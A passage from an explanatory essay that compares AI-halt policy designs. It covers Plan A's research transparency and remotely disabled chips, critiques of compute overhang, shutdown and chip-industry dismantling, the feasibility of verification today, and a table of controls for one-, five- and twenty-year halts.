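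Companies would have to publish nearly all their research. As Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, anyone could see the training code, designs and results that a company's own researchers see, and could run the same experiments. Only the weights, customer data and a few other sensitive items would stay protected. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the main purpose is to help governments and companies make better decisions. The plan would also make it harder for either to abuse power in secret.

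Public research would make many rules easier to enforce, because competitors would quickly notice a violation. Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes how outside evaluation works now. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could see all the information. But if research were public, companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

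Plan A's greatest drawback for the length of a halt is that publication can't be undone. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that people could use the new methods to improve open models they already have. In Barnett's terms, Plan A would contribute to one of the nearly irreversible developments. The plan's reliance on added compute is meant to limit this. Plan A also leaves researchers free to exchange ideas, so it avoids most of the free-speech problems in MIRI's draft.

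Plan A would let the number of chips grow enormously but make them easy to destroy. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within the other country's reach. The chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending coded permission. If either side broke the agreement, the other could cut off permission and destroy the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a similar deterrent, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI alone.

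*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that the plan builds up a gigantic overhang of computing power. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

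The threat to destroy the chips would have to work within days, and governments might not carry it out. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own in return and end up relatively weaker. In 2040 under Plan A, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the old chips that both countries keep in storage, out of each other's reach. To prevent the other from rebuilding quickly, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that any president would order that, and so far the objection seems stronger than the answers to it.

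Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories first, and let capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could easily add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips the economy had come to depend on. Forethought concedes that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware, and that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be easier to control than small, efficient ones. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, accepts that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

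### Shutting down research or the chip industry

AI 2040 also includes a shutdown scenario, Plan S, in which governments stop frontier training and forbid research on better algorithms. It expects progress to slow at least tenfold. Plan S is simpler than Plan A and has fewer details that could go wrong, but AI companies would fight it. AI 2040 also says that the agreement would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the world would then need something like Plan A anyway.

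Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to expect a very long freeze to fail. Arms treaties seldom outlast the political conditions that produced them. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted decades but ended in 2026. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's equipment was enough to build a dangerous model, and stopping that progress entirely might require authoritarian measures. A long delay would also postpone whatever help AI could give against pandemics, wars and other dangers.

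Some readers of Plan A responded that governments could make a collapse less dangerous by dismantling the chip industry first. One proposed destroying much of the existing supply of AI chips, the most advanced factories, and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. Governments would also scrap the equipment for building those machines and disperse the engineers so that their tacit knowledge would fade. Another reader would phase out both the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the older generation, which can also make useful AI chips.

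The main benefit of dismantling the infrastructure is a longer breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that then wanted to race might need a decade or more to rebuild it. A frontier training run on a large company's existing chips would take about two months.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure that it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to do either, so the physical obstacle to building superintelligence matters more than the notice.

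Destroying the most advanced factories would cause a large economic loss and hurt people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, because the same factories make processors for phones and other computers. The reader who proposed destroying them expected a stock market crash but little effect outside the AI industry, which seems too optimistic. Inspectors could instead let the factories run and stop only the production of AI chips, which they can recognize by their large, fast memory and specialized circuits. That would be much cheaper, but a government that expelled the inspectors could switch back to making AI chips fairly quickly.

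One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, even though it would make a hidden stock of chips more valuable. Another commenter guessed that heavy limits on chip supply would buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continued. That estimate holds only if progress slows a great deal once researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

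### Whether the controls could work today

The chip industry is still concentrated enough to control. According to figures Scher and colleagues collected in 2025, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. However, China is building its own supply chain, and inspecting it under an agreement would require China's consent.

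Most existing chips are also easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. But the remaining 1% matters because it could still include enough chips for a covert project. The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing quickly, according to *The Closing Window*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If someone could bring them together unnoticed, they would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks.

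Tools for checking what chips do are less advanced. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment Plan A relies on would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls inside the chips to take two to five years. Prototypes exist, but nobody has shown that they can withstand a determined government.

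A halt that began now would therefore have to start with inspectors on site or with chips switched off. A one-year halt might end before better tools were ready. Politics is also an obstacle. Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and MIRI's paper says that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist.

### Requirements for one, five and twenty years

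The table combines these designs with the evidence on algorithms, know-how and rivalry. It assumes that a dangerous model would take about as much compute as today's largest training runs, and that the legal limit starts near 10²⁴ FLOP. The entries are judgments, not settled requirements.

| | About 1 year | About 5 years | About 20 years | Finding behind the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Ban | Ban, and lower the limit if methods improve quickly | Ban, with a limit that probably keeps falling | A fixed limit survives progress of 60-fold a year for one year, 4-fold for five and 1.4-fold for twenty |
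| Large data centers | Inspect | Inspect, and account for nearly every chip | Inspect whatever remains | The covert-project forecast depends on how many chips stay hidden |
| Clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100s | Leave alone | Register | Register, and lower the 16-chip limit | Scher and colleagues: 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but a frontier run would take them decades |
| New AI chips | Track | Cap production | Stop nearly all production | Chips that accumulate shorten the delay and help a cheater catch up |
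| Chip factories and lithography | Leave alone | Inspect | Dismantle the most advanced, or inspect permanently | Scher and colleagues: rebuilding could take a decade or more |
| Human research on general training methods | Mostly leave alone | Restrict | Restrict, including work on new approaches | *The Closing Window*: restraint beyond a few months probably needs research limits |
| AI systems that do AI research | Restrict inside frontier companies | Restrict in all large data centers | Restrict wherever such models can run | METR found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research |
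| Unreleased frontier weights | Seal and guard | Seal and guard | Seal and guard, but expect some copies to escape | *The Closing Window*: nobody can verify deletion |
| Ordinary use of existing models | Leave alone | Allow, mainly at monitored sites | Allow while enough chips remain | Scher and colleagues: existing models need fewer controls than new training |
| Published papers and open weights | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Nobody can recall the copies |

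The one-year column is more lenient on research than Barnett advises, because a limit a thousand times below the frontier leaves a wide margin. If governments set the limit at today's frontier instead, researchers could use better methods to pass today's capabilities within months, so restrictions on research would matter from the start.

Between one year and five, the difficulty shifts from restraining a few large companies to restraining thousands of smaller organizations and individual researchers. Governments would also have to maintain the agreement through elections and changes of leadership. They might not need strict research limits if progress at fixed compute is as slow as the MIT experiments suggest, but they would learn this only after the halt had begun.

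In a twenty-year halt, what happens to the chips now in use matters less, since most would wear out well before the end. A ban on making new chips would gradually shrink the supply without anyone having to destroy a data center. It would also take away the AI services that a shorter halt could leave running, and people who relied on them would have a growing reason to demand that the factories reopen.
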